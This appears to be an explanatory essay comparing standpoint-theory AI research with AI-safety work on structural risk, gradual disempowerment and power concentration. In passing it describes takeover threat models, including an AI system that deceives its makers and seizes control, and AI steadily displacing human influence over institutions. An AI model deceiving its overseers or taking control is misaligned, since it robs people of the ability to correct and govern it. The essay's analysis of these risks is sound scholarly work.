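# Standpoint-Driven AI Research Agendas and Research on Structural Risk and Power Concentration: Do They Converge?

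## What are the two research programs being compared?

Standpoint theory is a family of theories about knowledge that took shape in feminist scholarship in the 1970s. Its defenders hold that people's place in a society affects what they can easily learn about it. They add that people with little power are often well placed to notice what powerful people miss, so research on power should begin from the lives of marginalized groups. Structural risk is a newer idea from AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It covers harm that arises from incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, rather than from faulty systems or malicious users.

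Safety researchers who study structural risk now write about gradual disempowerment (the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them), workers' loss of bargaining power once employers can do without them, and surveillance as a means of control. Someone who applied standpoint theorists' advice to AI might arrive at much the same list, even though the two programs appear at first to have little to do with each other. No single work seems to have made the full comparison, so anyone who makes it has to reconstruct some of the steps.

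In this comparison, the *standpoint program* is AI research that takes its questions from the lives of marginalized people, whether or not it cites standpoint theory. The *structural-risk program* is AI safety research on harms that arise from incentives, institutions and the distribution of power. Neither is an organization, and a researcher could work in both.

### Harding's argument

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, one of the best-known defenses of standpoint theory, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) begins by asking why some openly political research turned out less distorted than research that aimed at neutrality. Over the previous two decades, feminist researchers in biology and the social sciences had repeatedly found sexist assumptions in work that its authors believed to be neutral. Their success was puzzling because politics is ordinarily thought to spoil research.

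Harding argues that repeating an experiment cannot expose an assumption that every team shares. Repetition tends to reveal values peculiar to the first team, because the teams differ while the phenomenon stays the same. She grants some force to the reply that the earlier scientists were careless and the feminists simply applied the existing methods more rigorously, but thinks it overlooks this limit. Much of the trouble also enters before checking starts, when researchers choose a problem and define its main concepts. Philosophers call this stage the context of discovery, and conventional accounts of method leave it largely unregulated.

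Harding calls the higher standard *strong objectivity*. Researchers who meet it subject the values and interests that their whole community shares to the same causal scrutiny as the thing they study. A community will do this badly from the inside, so she wants its members to take their questions from the lives of people whom the community has pushed to the margins. Harding supports objectivity but thinks the conventional standard is too weak. She also rejects relativism, holding that feminist and sexist claims about women usually conflict, just as the claim that the earth is round conflicts with the claim that it is flat. She doesn't expect the results to be free of values, because they will still carry the assumptions of their own era.

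The idea that a low social position can be a good starting point for understanding society is much older than feminism. In Hegel's account of the struggle between a master and a slave, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* retells it, the slave reaches a free consciousness by struggling against the master and by doing physical work that changes the world. Later readers concluded that people understand oppression better from the slave's side. Marx and Engels, and after them the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács, put the industrial working class in the slave's place, arguing that the people whose labor produces capital have a better starting point for understanding class society than the people who own it. In the 1970s several feminist thinkers, working independently, asked what would follow from analyzing the relation between women and men in the same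 way.

Harding drops one part of this inheritance, the traditional Marxist view that the industrial worker is the single ideal knower and that the lives of peasants, slaves and women are worse starting points for inquiry. She argues that there are many marginalized lives, some in conflict with others, and that each is a good place to begin explaining some part of the social order.

Harding argues that the view from below is better because what people at the top do every day both organizes and limits their understanding of the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Māori in New Zealand had to learn English to survive under colonization, while the colonizers could manage without learning Māori, so only the Māori had to understand both worlds. It also borrows a simpler example from the philosopher Terri Elliot, in which one person walks up to a building and sees an entrance,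 while another arrives in a wheelchair and sees stairs with no ramp.

Elliot's case shows how modest the claim is. The woman in the wheelchair thinks of a question that never occurs to the other visitor, but she can't learn from her own experience who approved the stairs or what the building code required. She would have to study architects and officials to find out. Harding insists on the same limit. She writes that marginalized lives supply the problems and the research agenda but "not the solutions". The answers often lie in the beliefs and activities of the people at the center who make policy. This may be the most important point in her paper for a comparison with AI safety, because it means that a researcher who follows her advice should often end up studying the powerful.

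### The method, step by step

Harding gives no numbered procedure, but one can assemble a procedure from what she writes:

1. Choose a part of the social order and find the people whom it puts at a disadvantage, preferably several groups, since their situations differ.
2. Learn how these people understand their own lives. Harding's demands on outsiders are heavy here. They must listen attentively, study the group's history and hopes, take risks for its causes, and examine their own part in its disadvantage.
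3. Take something ordinary in those lives, treat it as a thing that needs explaining, and put it as a question.
4. Follow the question to wherever the answer lies, and test that answer against evidence.
5. Ask why the field had not raised the question before, and which shared assumption had hidden it.
6. Begin again from a different marginalized life and see what the first account left out.

Harding's main illustration comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Smith looked at women's daily activities and saw that society assigns them the work that men don't want to do for themselves, above all the care of bodies, including those of babies, old people, the sick, men, and the women themselves. Women also clean and look after the places where those bodies live and work. Everybody knew this, but it seemed too natural to need an explanation. Smith asked why this work falls mainly to women, and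 what happens to the economy, the state, the family and the schools when a society gives bodily and emotional work to one group and "head" work to another.

Those questions start from women's housework and care for the sick, but answering them means studying institutions, and men's lives as much as women's. Smith also argued that sociologists had overlooked them because women's care work freed men in the ruling groups to immerse themselves in abstract concepts, and the better the women did it, the less the men noticed that it was work. Harding finds the same oversight in sociobiologists who called female altruism natural, and in Marxists who wrote about working-class labor without asking who did the housework. The Marxists' example is a good reason for the sixth step, because they had started from a marginalized life, that of the wage worker, and still missed what was going on in his home.

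In Harding's theory, anyone can use the standpoint method to produce knowledge, not only the oppressed. She points out that Hegel was not a slave and that Marx, Engels and Lukács were not proletarians. She counts John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass among the men who produced original feminist knowledge, and she wants the men in other liberation movements to do the same, though she also wants women to direct those movements' agendas. Her theory doesn't imply that whatever a marginalized person believes is true. Whether researchers should still defer to marginalized people about AI is a separate dispute.

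For standpoint theorists, a standpoint is a critical understanding of power relations that people reach from a marginalized position by reflecting and struggling together. It is also misread as something a person has by birth, which confuses it with a perspective, which everybody has because of their social position. Harding wrote in 1991, "It is an achievement" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and philosophers now call this the *achievement thesis*. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gives a reason to believe it. She argued that the stereotypes through which white Americans saw Black women in domestic service, such as the faithful and obedient "Mammy", also shaped how Black women saw themselves. If that's right, experience alone doesn't give people a standpoint. They first have to free themselves from others' images of them, and they seldom manage that alone.

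The achievement thesis is in some tension with the examples of Hegel and Marx. Hegel took part in no slave revolt, so if a standpoint requires struggle alongside the group, he can't have had one. Yet Harding credits him with an insight available only from the slave's activities. The most likely resolution is that an outsider can start thinking from a marginalized life without having achieved the standpoint, but depends on people who have achieved it and does worse the less contact he has with them.

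Harding calls a starting point in marginalized lives necessary for maximizing objectivity but not sufficient, so a researcher can begin there and still get things wrong. Both parts of this claim matter for a comparison with AI safety. If safety researchers who never considered marginalized lives arrived at the same questions, then the starting point was not needed to find those questions, though it might still improve the answers. A standpoint theorist would therefore have reason to welcome agreement between the two programs, but also a slight reason for concern.

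Harding's other qualification, in a footnote, is that standpoint theory depends, she thinks, on a society in which some marginalized people can observe the center, some of their voices can reach it, and some people at the center know marginalized lives closely. A totalitarian system, she argues, would be unlikely to produce such theories. Harding was writing in 1993 and did not have AI in mind, but if she is right, standpoint theorists have a reason to care about the distribution of power whatever their sympathies, because their method would stop working if power became concentrated enough.

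### How the idea entered AI research

*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) traces the connection between feminist theories of knowledge and AI back to at least 1998, when Alison Adam's book *Artificial Knowing* used feminist epistemology to question whether the AI research of the time was as universal as its practitioners supposed. This remained a specialist interest for a long time, but two publications in 2020 brought questions about power to a much wider technical audience.

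One was the *Nature* essay "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power", by the computer scientist Pratyusha Ria Kalluri. Kalluri had given a talk on the same theme in 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. At the time, the field discussed ethics in terms of what was *fair* and *transparent*. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Kalluri doubted the field's definitions of these words and warned of "ethics-washing", in which an initiative looks ethical but changes little. She also argued that researchers who believe their field is neutral fail to notice biased data and build systems that serve the powerful. This is very close to Harding's point about assumptions that a whole community shares. Kalluri wanted researchers to expose systems that concentrate power and to build new ones with the communities that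 AI affects.

Industry guidance has since adopted her maxim. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) uses it to steer product teams away from the word "bias", partly because bias has too many mathematical definitions for engineers to work with, and partly because the word leaves out harms such as disinformation and the loss of social trust. It advises teams to think instead about imbalances of power and how to shift power toward users. It also encourages staff to talk openly about what their company is and isn't willing to do, which is very different from Kalluri's critique of the field but recognizably derived from it.

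The other publication was a book by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes their definition of data feminism as a way of thinking about data and its limits that draws on direct experience, a commitment to action, and intersectional feminist thought, which holds that gender, race, class and other divisions shape one another. They offer seven principles for people who work with data. The first two are to study how power operates and to challenge it. The next four are to take feeling and bodily experience seriously, to question binary categories and the rankings that come with them, to draw on many perspectives, and to interpret data in light of the unequal conditions that produced them. The seventh, which is also relevant to Smith's care workers, is to show the labor that goes into data science.

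In Ms. Magazine's *“Data Feminism” Presents an Intersectional Feminist Way to Think About Data Science* (2020), D'Ignazio and Klein describe a case that closely fits Harding's argument. Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American graduate student at MIT, was using face-analysis software for a class project when she found that it could not detect her face. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru went on to evaluate three commercial systems and found that they were up to forty-four times more likely to misclassify darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. D'Ignazio and Klein attribute the failure to data, because women of color made up a tiny fraction of both the training images and the benchmark images used for testing. The benchmark matters most here. Because it had the same gap as the training data, developers could have repeated their tests on it indefinitely without discovering the fault.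 Buolamwini's own experience raised a question that could be answered by examining what the developers had done.

*Data Feminism* (D'Ignazio and Klein, 2020) cites Harding by name but slightly changes her idea of strong objectivity, describing it as centering the perspectives, or standpoints, of groups that knowledge-making usually excludes. This description treats "perspective" and "standpoint" as synonyms, though standpoint theorists carefully distinguish them, and it focuses on inclusion, whereas Harding focused on scrutinizing a research community's shared beliefs. According to the book's principle on pluralism, as reprinted in *I Am Human, Just Like You* (2024), the most complete knowledge comes from combining many perspectives, with priority for "local, Indigenous, and experiential ways of knowing". Harding would agree about drawing on many lives, but she treats experience as a source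 of questions, while the principle treats it as a source of knowledge with a claim to priority. Much AI research that invokes standpoint theory inherits this broader version.

By 2024 Klein and D'Ignazio thought the principles needed reworking for AI. They proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent, and put much more weight on economic power, since corporations had by then captured most AI research and deployment. One of their examples is tenant screening. Landlords buy automated ratings that draw on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores, so they can know almost everything about an applicant. Tenants have no comparable tool for finding out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects buildings. A fairness researcher would probably try to make the ratings more accurate across racial groups, while Klein and D'Ignazio would rather build systems that give tenants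 more power.

Two recent papers apply standpoint theory by name. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) examine what happens when developers discard disagreement. For example, if several people label a social media post as hateful or harmless and the developer keeps only the majority's answer, the best-informed judgment is lost when the one dissenter is also the only labeler who recognizes a slur in the post. Fazelpour and Fleisher rest part of their case on three claims that they find common to standpoint theorists: what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation; a standpoint is a set of resources, such as concepts and habits of attention, that a group achieves through critical reflection on oppression and resistance to it; and having a standpoint can give people an advantage in knowledge.

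For Fazelpour and Fleisher, then, a developer can't obtain a standpoint just by recruiting labelers from the right demographic group. Outsiders can acquire one too, if they take part in the group's own inquiry. On their view, a standpoint helps people answer questions as well as ask good ones. For example, someone with the right standpoint will be better at telling whether a remark is a harmful microaggression. They limit this advantage to certain subjects, chiefly a group's own social circumstances and the actions that sustain its oppression. A standpoint would therefore help someone judge how a welfare office treats claimants, but would do little to help them forecast how capable AI systems will be in ten years. Fazelpour and Fleisher also concede that one can defend a similar conclusion on weaker assumptions, since a plain empiricist who thinks that different people hold different evidence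 also has reason to preserve disagreement.

In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) apply the theory to AI research communities. They are graduate students at private American universities, and they used collaborative autoethnography, a method in which researchers analyze their own experience as a group. They recorded sixteen hours of discussion over six months and drew three stories from it. In one, students in an introductory data science course had to predict insurance risk from medical records. The assignment required them first to remove people whose data lay too far from the norm, on the grounds that such cases were noise and would make the model worse. The students noticed that people like themselves were among those they had to delete. One discussion question was about who was being dropped, but everyone then continued with the cleaned dataset because an automatic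 grader would accept nothing else.

This is three people's account of their own education, so we can't learn from it how common such courses are. But on Harding's view, such an account doesn't need to settle anything. It raises the question of who decides which people count as noise, which somebody would then have to investigate among instructors, textbook writers and the firms that use such models.

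Most of this work is smaller in scale than the risks AI safety researchers fear. It deals with labels, datasets, design workshops and classrooms, but it repeatedly encounters problems caused by the wider distribution of power. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), which describes feminist workshops for data labelers, repeats a warning about "participation-washing", the token involvement of affected people in a process where they gain no real power. The warning is especially pressing in AI because development has become so centralized and corporate. Participants may raise an excellent question that only a company's employees can act on, and the company has no obligation to do so.

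### Structural risk and power concentration

The structural-risk program has a much shorter history. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that policy analysts divided the dangers of AI into two categories. *Misuse* meant that a person used AI unethically, for instance to make a fake video for political disruption, and *accident* meant that a system behaved in ways its makers had not intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They thought both categories directed attention to the last step in the causal chain, the bad user or the faulty machine, and they proposed a third category, *structure*, for the ways technology changes the environment and incentives that people act under.

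Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, the trains made the catastrophe more likely even though they ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them. A rough test is to ask whether the risk would have fallen much if a single person had behaved better. If not, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest viewing the situation like an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may explain more than the event that set off the slide.

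AI can change a structure, and existing structures can make AI more dangerous. For example, AI can make missile submarines easier to track, so that a nuclear power fears losing its ability to retaliate and feels pressure to strike early in a crisis. The influence of existing structures can be seen in a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. An oversensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside its competitors, and the engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Different incentives would have helped, and better engineers might have too.

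Zwetsloot and Dafoe briefly mentioned three effects closer to ordinary life. AI could produce monopolies if increasing returns to scale favor big companies, displace labor if it makes capital a more attractive substitute for workers, and erode privacy if it makes data easier to collect, distribute and sell. All three topics would be familiar to a standpoint researcher. To study such problems, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to recruit social scientists and historians, who know how outcomes like war and segregation can arise without anyone necessarily wanting them, but they did not suggest starting with the people whom segregation harmed.

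*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, notes that the category overlaps with accident and misuse, and that anyone who reserves it for cases where structural causes are "especially important" must accept a vague boundary. The Uber crash, for example, was plainly both an accident and a structural failure. The word "structural" also raises a political worry. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that it sounds to him as if no particular person or organization was in the wrong.

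Harding, too, puts little weight on bad intentions as an explanation, even though she directs researchers to study the people at the center. She says repeatedly that members of dominant groups can mean well and still sustain an unjust order. But she also asks who benefits from any given structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe barely ask that, and they describe structural risks as collective ones that rivals share an interest in reducing. That description fits nuclear war better than it fits a monopoly, because a monopoly benefits the monopolist.

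*Power concentration* is the gathering of economic, political or military power in a few human hands by means of AI. Unlike gradual disempowerment, it has human winners, which raises questions about who benefits. It also spans more than one category of the threefold division, since a small group could seize power deliberately, which would be misuse, or a company could become dominant without anyone planning it, because its costs fall as it grows. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a work of political philosophy on how people use AI systems to exercise power over others, argues that using concentrated power well is not enough to justify it. It also matters how people exercise power and whether they are the right people to hold it. A company could run a search engine or content filter that treats everyone well and still lack legitimate authority over what they read. The paper therefore finds participatory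 design insufficient, because consulting the public changes little if the company still makes the final decision.

### Four levels of convergence

Researchers in both programs discuss power, but they may still disagree about a good deal, so it helps to judge agreement, or *convergence*, separately at four levels. Two researchers converge on *topic* if they study the same harm, and on *causal mechanism* if they also explain it in the same way. They converge on *priority* if they rank it similarly against other problems that compete for money and attention, and on *remedy* if they would do the same thing about it.

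Agreement on topic is the easiest of these to reach, since economists of every political persuasion study unemployment. Agreement on mechanism is harder, and it tends to bring some agreement on remedy, because people who blame the same cause will often want to remove it. Two programs can agree on all the others and still differ on priority. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give several paragraphs to nuclear and military competition and a single sentence to monopoly, displaced labor and privacy together, whereas Klein and D'Ignazio put economic power under the first of their principles. Space is only a rough guide to how important an author thinks a subject is, but the difference here is clear.

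The two programs share a concern about monopoly, for example, but propose different remedies. *Participatory AI* (2025) comes from the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design, which holds that the people affected by a technology should control it. According to the paper, the present course of AI development "concentrates power while distributing risk". Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list monopolistic markets among the structural effects of AI. They trace these markets to returns to scale, and for structural problems in general they recommend that governments and companies create norms and institutions to coordinate changes in everyone's behavior. *Participatory AI* attributes the problem to an alliance of commercial and political interests. It calls for workers to own the AI tools they use, communities to govern the systems that shape civic life, and regulation like that of public utilities.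 The two remedies are compatible, but a government could adopt everything Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend without changing who owns AI.

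## Does starting from marginalized lives lead to the theory of gradual disempowerment?

The theory of gradual disempowerment is convenient for checking convergence because its best-known proponents set it out as six claims. For each claim, one can ask whether a researcher who started from a marginalized life would have arrived at it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilization as AI improves in small steps and companies, officials and consumers each do what seems sensible at the time. They think this could happen without either of the two scenarios that dominate discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In one, somebody uses AI to do something terrible, and in the other, a powerful AI system deceives its makers and seizes control.

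### The argument in six claims

The first claim is that the economy, culture and the state are currently "fairly aligned" with human beings. In AI safety, *alignment* usually means that an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, which are aligned to the degree that they satisfy what humans want. Nothing guarantees this alignment. Markets have supported trades that most people now find repugnant, and ideologies have driven people to genocide.

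According to the second claim, institutions stay aligned in two ways. *Explicit* alignment comes from deliberate steering, as when people vote or boycott a company. *Implicit* alignment comes from institutions' need for human labor and thought. The paper's example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it without deliberate steering, mostly out of self-interest, and the customer can buy it mainly because somebody pays her to work. Governments similarly need people to pay taxes and staff offices, which gives them a reason to educate those people and not to provoke them too far. Cultures also depend on their members, since customs that ruin a community tend to disappear with it.

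The third claim is that both kinds of alignment weaken if AI takes over the work and the thinking. The implicit kind weakens directly, because institutions no longer need people. The explicit kind weakens too, since people without wages have little to spend and so little to withhold in a boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs from earlier machines, which automated narrow tasks and left the harder ones to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do, and AI may come to handle both.

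"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that even reluctant organizations will replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human oversight will lose business to a firm that doesn't, and human labor is subject to taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI. People will also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which will make employers more dependent on AI. In a simplified model plotted in the paper, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that model is roughly right, good wages in the meantime don't show that workers are safe.

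Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people. The fourth claim is that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. For example, recommendation algorithms have made online content more addictive, and a more capable system could search for people's psychological weaknesses far more thoroughly.

The fifth claim is that losses in one institution spread to the others. It answers an obvious objection, which is that a healthy state could rescue people from a sick economy. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

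- The links between institutions carry harm as easily as they carry correction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both the law and public attitudes.
- A repair can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI destroys most wages, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can still eat, but they now depend on the government, while the government has stopped depending on their taxes (as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue).
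- The same incentives to replace people act on every institution at once, so there may be no healthy one left to do the rescuing.

The last claim is about the end of the process, when people have become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe version. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are now, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. Elections continue, crime is low and the economy grows, yet AI systems draft and interpret the laws, and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to people. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because suppliers no longer find it profitable to make what people need.

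Permanence is the hardest part of this claim to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it, so a terrible century followed by recovery would not qualify. The earlier claims need only describe a tendency, but this one must rule out any realistic recovery, and most of the support for it comes from the argument that decline in one institution spreads to others.

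### A reconstruction from the other side

No standpoint theorist seems to have derived these claims, so the derivation below is a reconstruction, using the procedure assembled earlier from Harding's work. Its weakness is that it starts from an imaginary person, while Harding would want the researcher to listen to real people.

A disabled woman who can't do paid work and lives on a government benefit pays little tax, has little to spend, and has no job from which she could strike. Suppose she has waited five months for a decision on her claim. People in her position may be so used to waiting that it hardly seems to need an explanation, but Harding would ask why the office keeps her waiting. One answer, perhaps among several, is that the office loses nothing by the delay because it doesn't need her for anything. She can vote and appeal, so the state has some explicit alignment with her interests,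 but it has almost no implicit alignment with them.

The second and third claims follow easily from this. If institutions neglect people they don't need, then a technology that made most people unnecessary would put them in her position. Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence". They presumably mean that no whole society has run without human labor, which is true. But some people within societies have long lived without much of this protection, and researchers can study their lives now.

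The woman's case doesn't prove the theory. The office may treat her badly because of stigma or a small budget, and it might treat her no better if it needed her. Retired people do little paid work either, yet many governments protect their pensions, perhaps because the retired vote in large numbers. If so, explicit alignment can do more on its own than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A researcher would want to compare groups that have similar political influence but differ in how much anyone needs their work.

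Harding's last step is to begin again from a different life. Dorothy Smith's care workers are a good choice, because their situation is nearly the reverse. Families, hospitals and employers depend heavily on women's care work, yet they don't serve the women especially well. An enslaved worker is a more extreme case, since a plantation can't function without her. An institution's need for someone's labor is therefore not enough to make it serve her well. She must also be able to refuse to work, which is difficult for a mother with a baby and dangerous for a slave. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by saying that past systems, however abhorrent, eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. On this account, dependence limits how badly an institution can treat people, but the limit is low enough to allow slavery.

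The fourth claim is probably the easiest to reach by starting from marginalized lives. Klein and D'Ignazio's tenants already know that landlords want to exclude applicants who look risky, and that screening software lets them do it more thoroughly. The fifth claim is harder to reach. A tenant who loses her home may then find it harder to keep a job or register to vote, so she has good reason to notice that troubles in different institutions make each other worse. But she can't observe a company using its profits to get favorable laws. To learn about that, she would have to study lobbyists and legislators, which Harding would advise anyway.

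Starting from these lives does not lead to the sixth claim, that humanity as a whole will lose power. The tenant sees her landlord gaining power and no sign that he will soon lose it too. Her situation suggests power concentration, in which some people win. The sixth claim needs a further argument that AI will also displace landlords, shareholders and ministers. Kulveit and colleagues offer one. They expect AI labor to become too fast and complex for its owners to oversee, and they cite Millidge (2025), who points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite owning so much at the start. But the aristocrats lost to other people, so the example shows only that property is an unreliable defense in a period of rapid growth. Whether AI systems could displace all owners depends on future technology and markets, and a marginalized position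 gives nobody special insight into those.

The nearest published parallel to this reconstruction is *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026), which considers what artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work) would mean for the Global South. In its pessimistic future, large parts of the Global South are "not exploited, they are bypassed". Informal economies carry on but lose contact with the AI-run systems that provide credit, insurance and government services. For people outside the elite, the result is a "gradual erosion of relevance". This is very close to the third claim, and it improves on a simpler account of exploitation, because an exploited worker still has an employer who needs her. But the paper also describes a hopeful future, in which remote regions get diagnosis and teaching as good as those in rich cities, and even in the pessimistic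 future, the people and companies that already have advantages become richer. Like the reconstruction, it therefore stops short of a theory in which the advantaged lose power too.

### Are institutions "fairly aligned" now?

The reconstruction conflicts most directly with the first claim, since neither the benefit claimant nor the care worker would readily agree that institutions give her what she wants. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate something like this objection in a footnote. They claim only that some mechanisms now keep institutions aligned to some degree and that AI threatens those mechanisms, not that institutions satisfy human preferences completely or in every instance. They also decline to argue about "whether or not these systems are ethical or just".

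The footnote also says that alignment concerns what humans want "individually or collectively". This phrase matters because a system can satisfy a population collectively while failing many of its members. The paper reports that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the United States economy and that payments for labor have stayed near 60 percent for over a century. These figures show that human buyers and workers still matter a great deal in total, but the figures would look the same if a tenth of the population received almost nothing. The paper's own explanation, that the economy serves the coffee drinker because she has money, suggests that alignment would be uneven, since this reason doesn't apply to people without money.

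One could test the premise by checking whether government policy follows the wishes of poor citizens as closely as those of rich ones, or whether businesses serve poor neighborhoods in proportion to their residents' needs. A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, makes the related argument that existing models of gradual disempowerment assume functioning institutions and a society capable of thinking clearly, then treat the decline of both as a consequence of dependence on AI. The post's author is new to the field and offers this as a framing for others to criticize, so it is weak evidence. But if institutions were already failing, it would be harder to tell how much of any later decline AI had caused.

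This weakens the theory less than one might expect. The theory is about a change, so it requires only that institutions start with some alignment with human interests that AI could destroy. Someone could think present institutions are deeply unjust and still fear that they will get worse. Present injustice may even support the theory in one respect, because it shows that institutions can neglect a group for generations without collapsing or correcting themselves.

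The uneven starting point does affect what counts as success. If people kept exactly the influence they have now, that could reasonably count as avoiding the disempowerment that "Gradual Disempowerment" describes, but the benefit claimant would still be waiting for her decision.

Kulveit and colleagues' own comparison with Indigenous peoples raises the same difficulty. They illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which they describe as in some ways more vibrant than ever. Modern tools have helped artists make more elaborate traditional work, and digital media have spread cultural knowledge and strengthened ties between tribes. Yet these cultures are marginal within modern states, and human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position beside a culture that AI systems produce and consume. They call this outcome "not obviously bad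 in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to steer how culture changes.

The comparison implies that something like relative disempowerment has already happened to real people, whose history is therefore evidence about it. But it takes up only one paragraph and concerns the result rather than the cause. Indigenous peoples became marginal because governments and settlers took their land and benefited from it, not through a drift that nobody intended. A standpoint researcher would treat the comparison as the start of an inquiry. She might ask whether colonial governments dealt more fairly with Indigenous nations while they still needed them as allies and trading partners, and how well treaties protected those nations once that need had passed. The answers would help show whether explicit alignment can survive the loss of implicit alignment, and the whole theory depends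 on that question.

### What should researchers measure?

The disagreement about whose preferences count reappears in proposals for measurement. Kulveit and colleagues want to track human influence across a whole society. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of output, separately from labor and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content humans create and how common close relationships with AI are. For politics, they would track AI's role in lawmaking and the complexity of legislation, since people can't easily influence laws they don't understand. They acknowledge that this is difficult, partly because there is often no outside reference point for how well an institution is aligned.

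These indicators describe humans as one group, apart from a suggestion to follow how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centered industries, so they could miss shifts in influence between groups of people. Suppose researchers could score everyone's influence from 0 to 10, and half the population starts at 8 and the other half at 2, for an average of 5. If everybody loses two points, the average falls to 3 but the gap between the halves stays at six points, so a researcher who watched only the gap would miss the loss. If the upper half instead gains two points and the lower half loses two, the gap widens to ten points but the average stays at 5, so a researcher who watched only the average would miss the change.

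For a measure of gaps, one can turn to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, who propose an index modeled partly on existing measures of democracy and human development. They argue that research on bias in particular systems can overlook imbalances of power that build up across a whole society. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, they treat power as a relationship between two parties, A and B, and describe A's power over B with a list of six items:

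(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

*Bases* are the resources A could use, such as money or data, and *means* are the ways A uses them. *Scope* covers the parts of B's behavior that A can affect, and *degree* is how much A changes the probability that B acts in a given way. *Costs* are what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up to comply. If a technology company funds a university department, for example, its money is a base, the grant is a means, and the department's choice of research topics falls within the scope. The degree is how much more likely the department becomes to choose a topic the company prefers.

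Kim and colleagues would describe these relationships among academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They propose a design but report no measurements, and they recommend that a varied panel of experts settle the details through repeated anonymous surveys. They chose anonymity partly because civil society representatives may not speak freely in front of prestigious experts from companies and universities, a worry familiar to standpoint theorists.

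Even so, a standpoint researcher wouldn't learn much about the tenant and the landlord from the design. Kim and colleagues place marginalized communities inside civil society, along with the general public, interest groups and nongovernmental organizations. If the well-off members of civil society gained power and the poorest lost it, the group's score might not change. Kim and colleagues say their four groups are a starting point, so the panel could fix this by dividing the groups further.

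A second limitation is that Kim and colleagues define power as a relation "among human actors" and deliberately leave out the power of algorithms themselves. If companies, officials and citizens all lost influence to AI systems at the same rate, disparities between them would stay about the same, and the index could remain steady throughout the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Researchers would need both programs' preferred measures, because neither would cover all of the other program's concerns.

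On a smaller scale, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "situational disempowerment" in people's actual use of language models. This means cases where relying on a model leads to, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really the user's own. Deferring to a model does not count by itself. *Who's in Charge?* connects this to the society-wide theory by imagining teams of people and AI whose work no longer expresses human values, but who beat purely human teams because they are faster or more capable. Breaking the usage data down by users' income or education would show whether some groups were losing their independence sooner than others.

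### Catastrophe from familiar harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to join the two literatures directly. She thinks researchers are mistaken to separate existential risks from ethical and social ones, as they usually do. She gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google to speak openly about existential risk. He said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious".

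The conventional view, which she calls the *decisive* hypothesis, is that AI causes a catastrophe through one abrupt event, such as the actions of an uncontrollable superintelligence. Her alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

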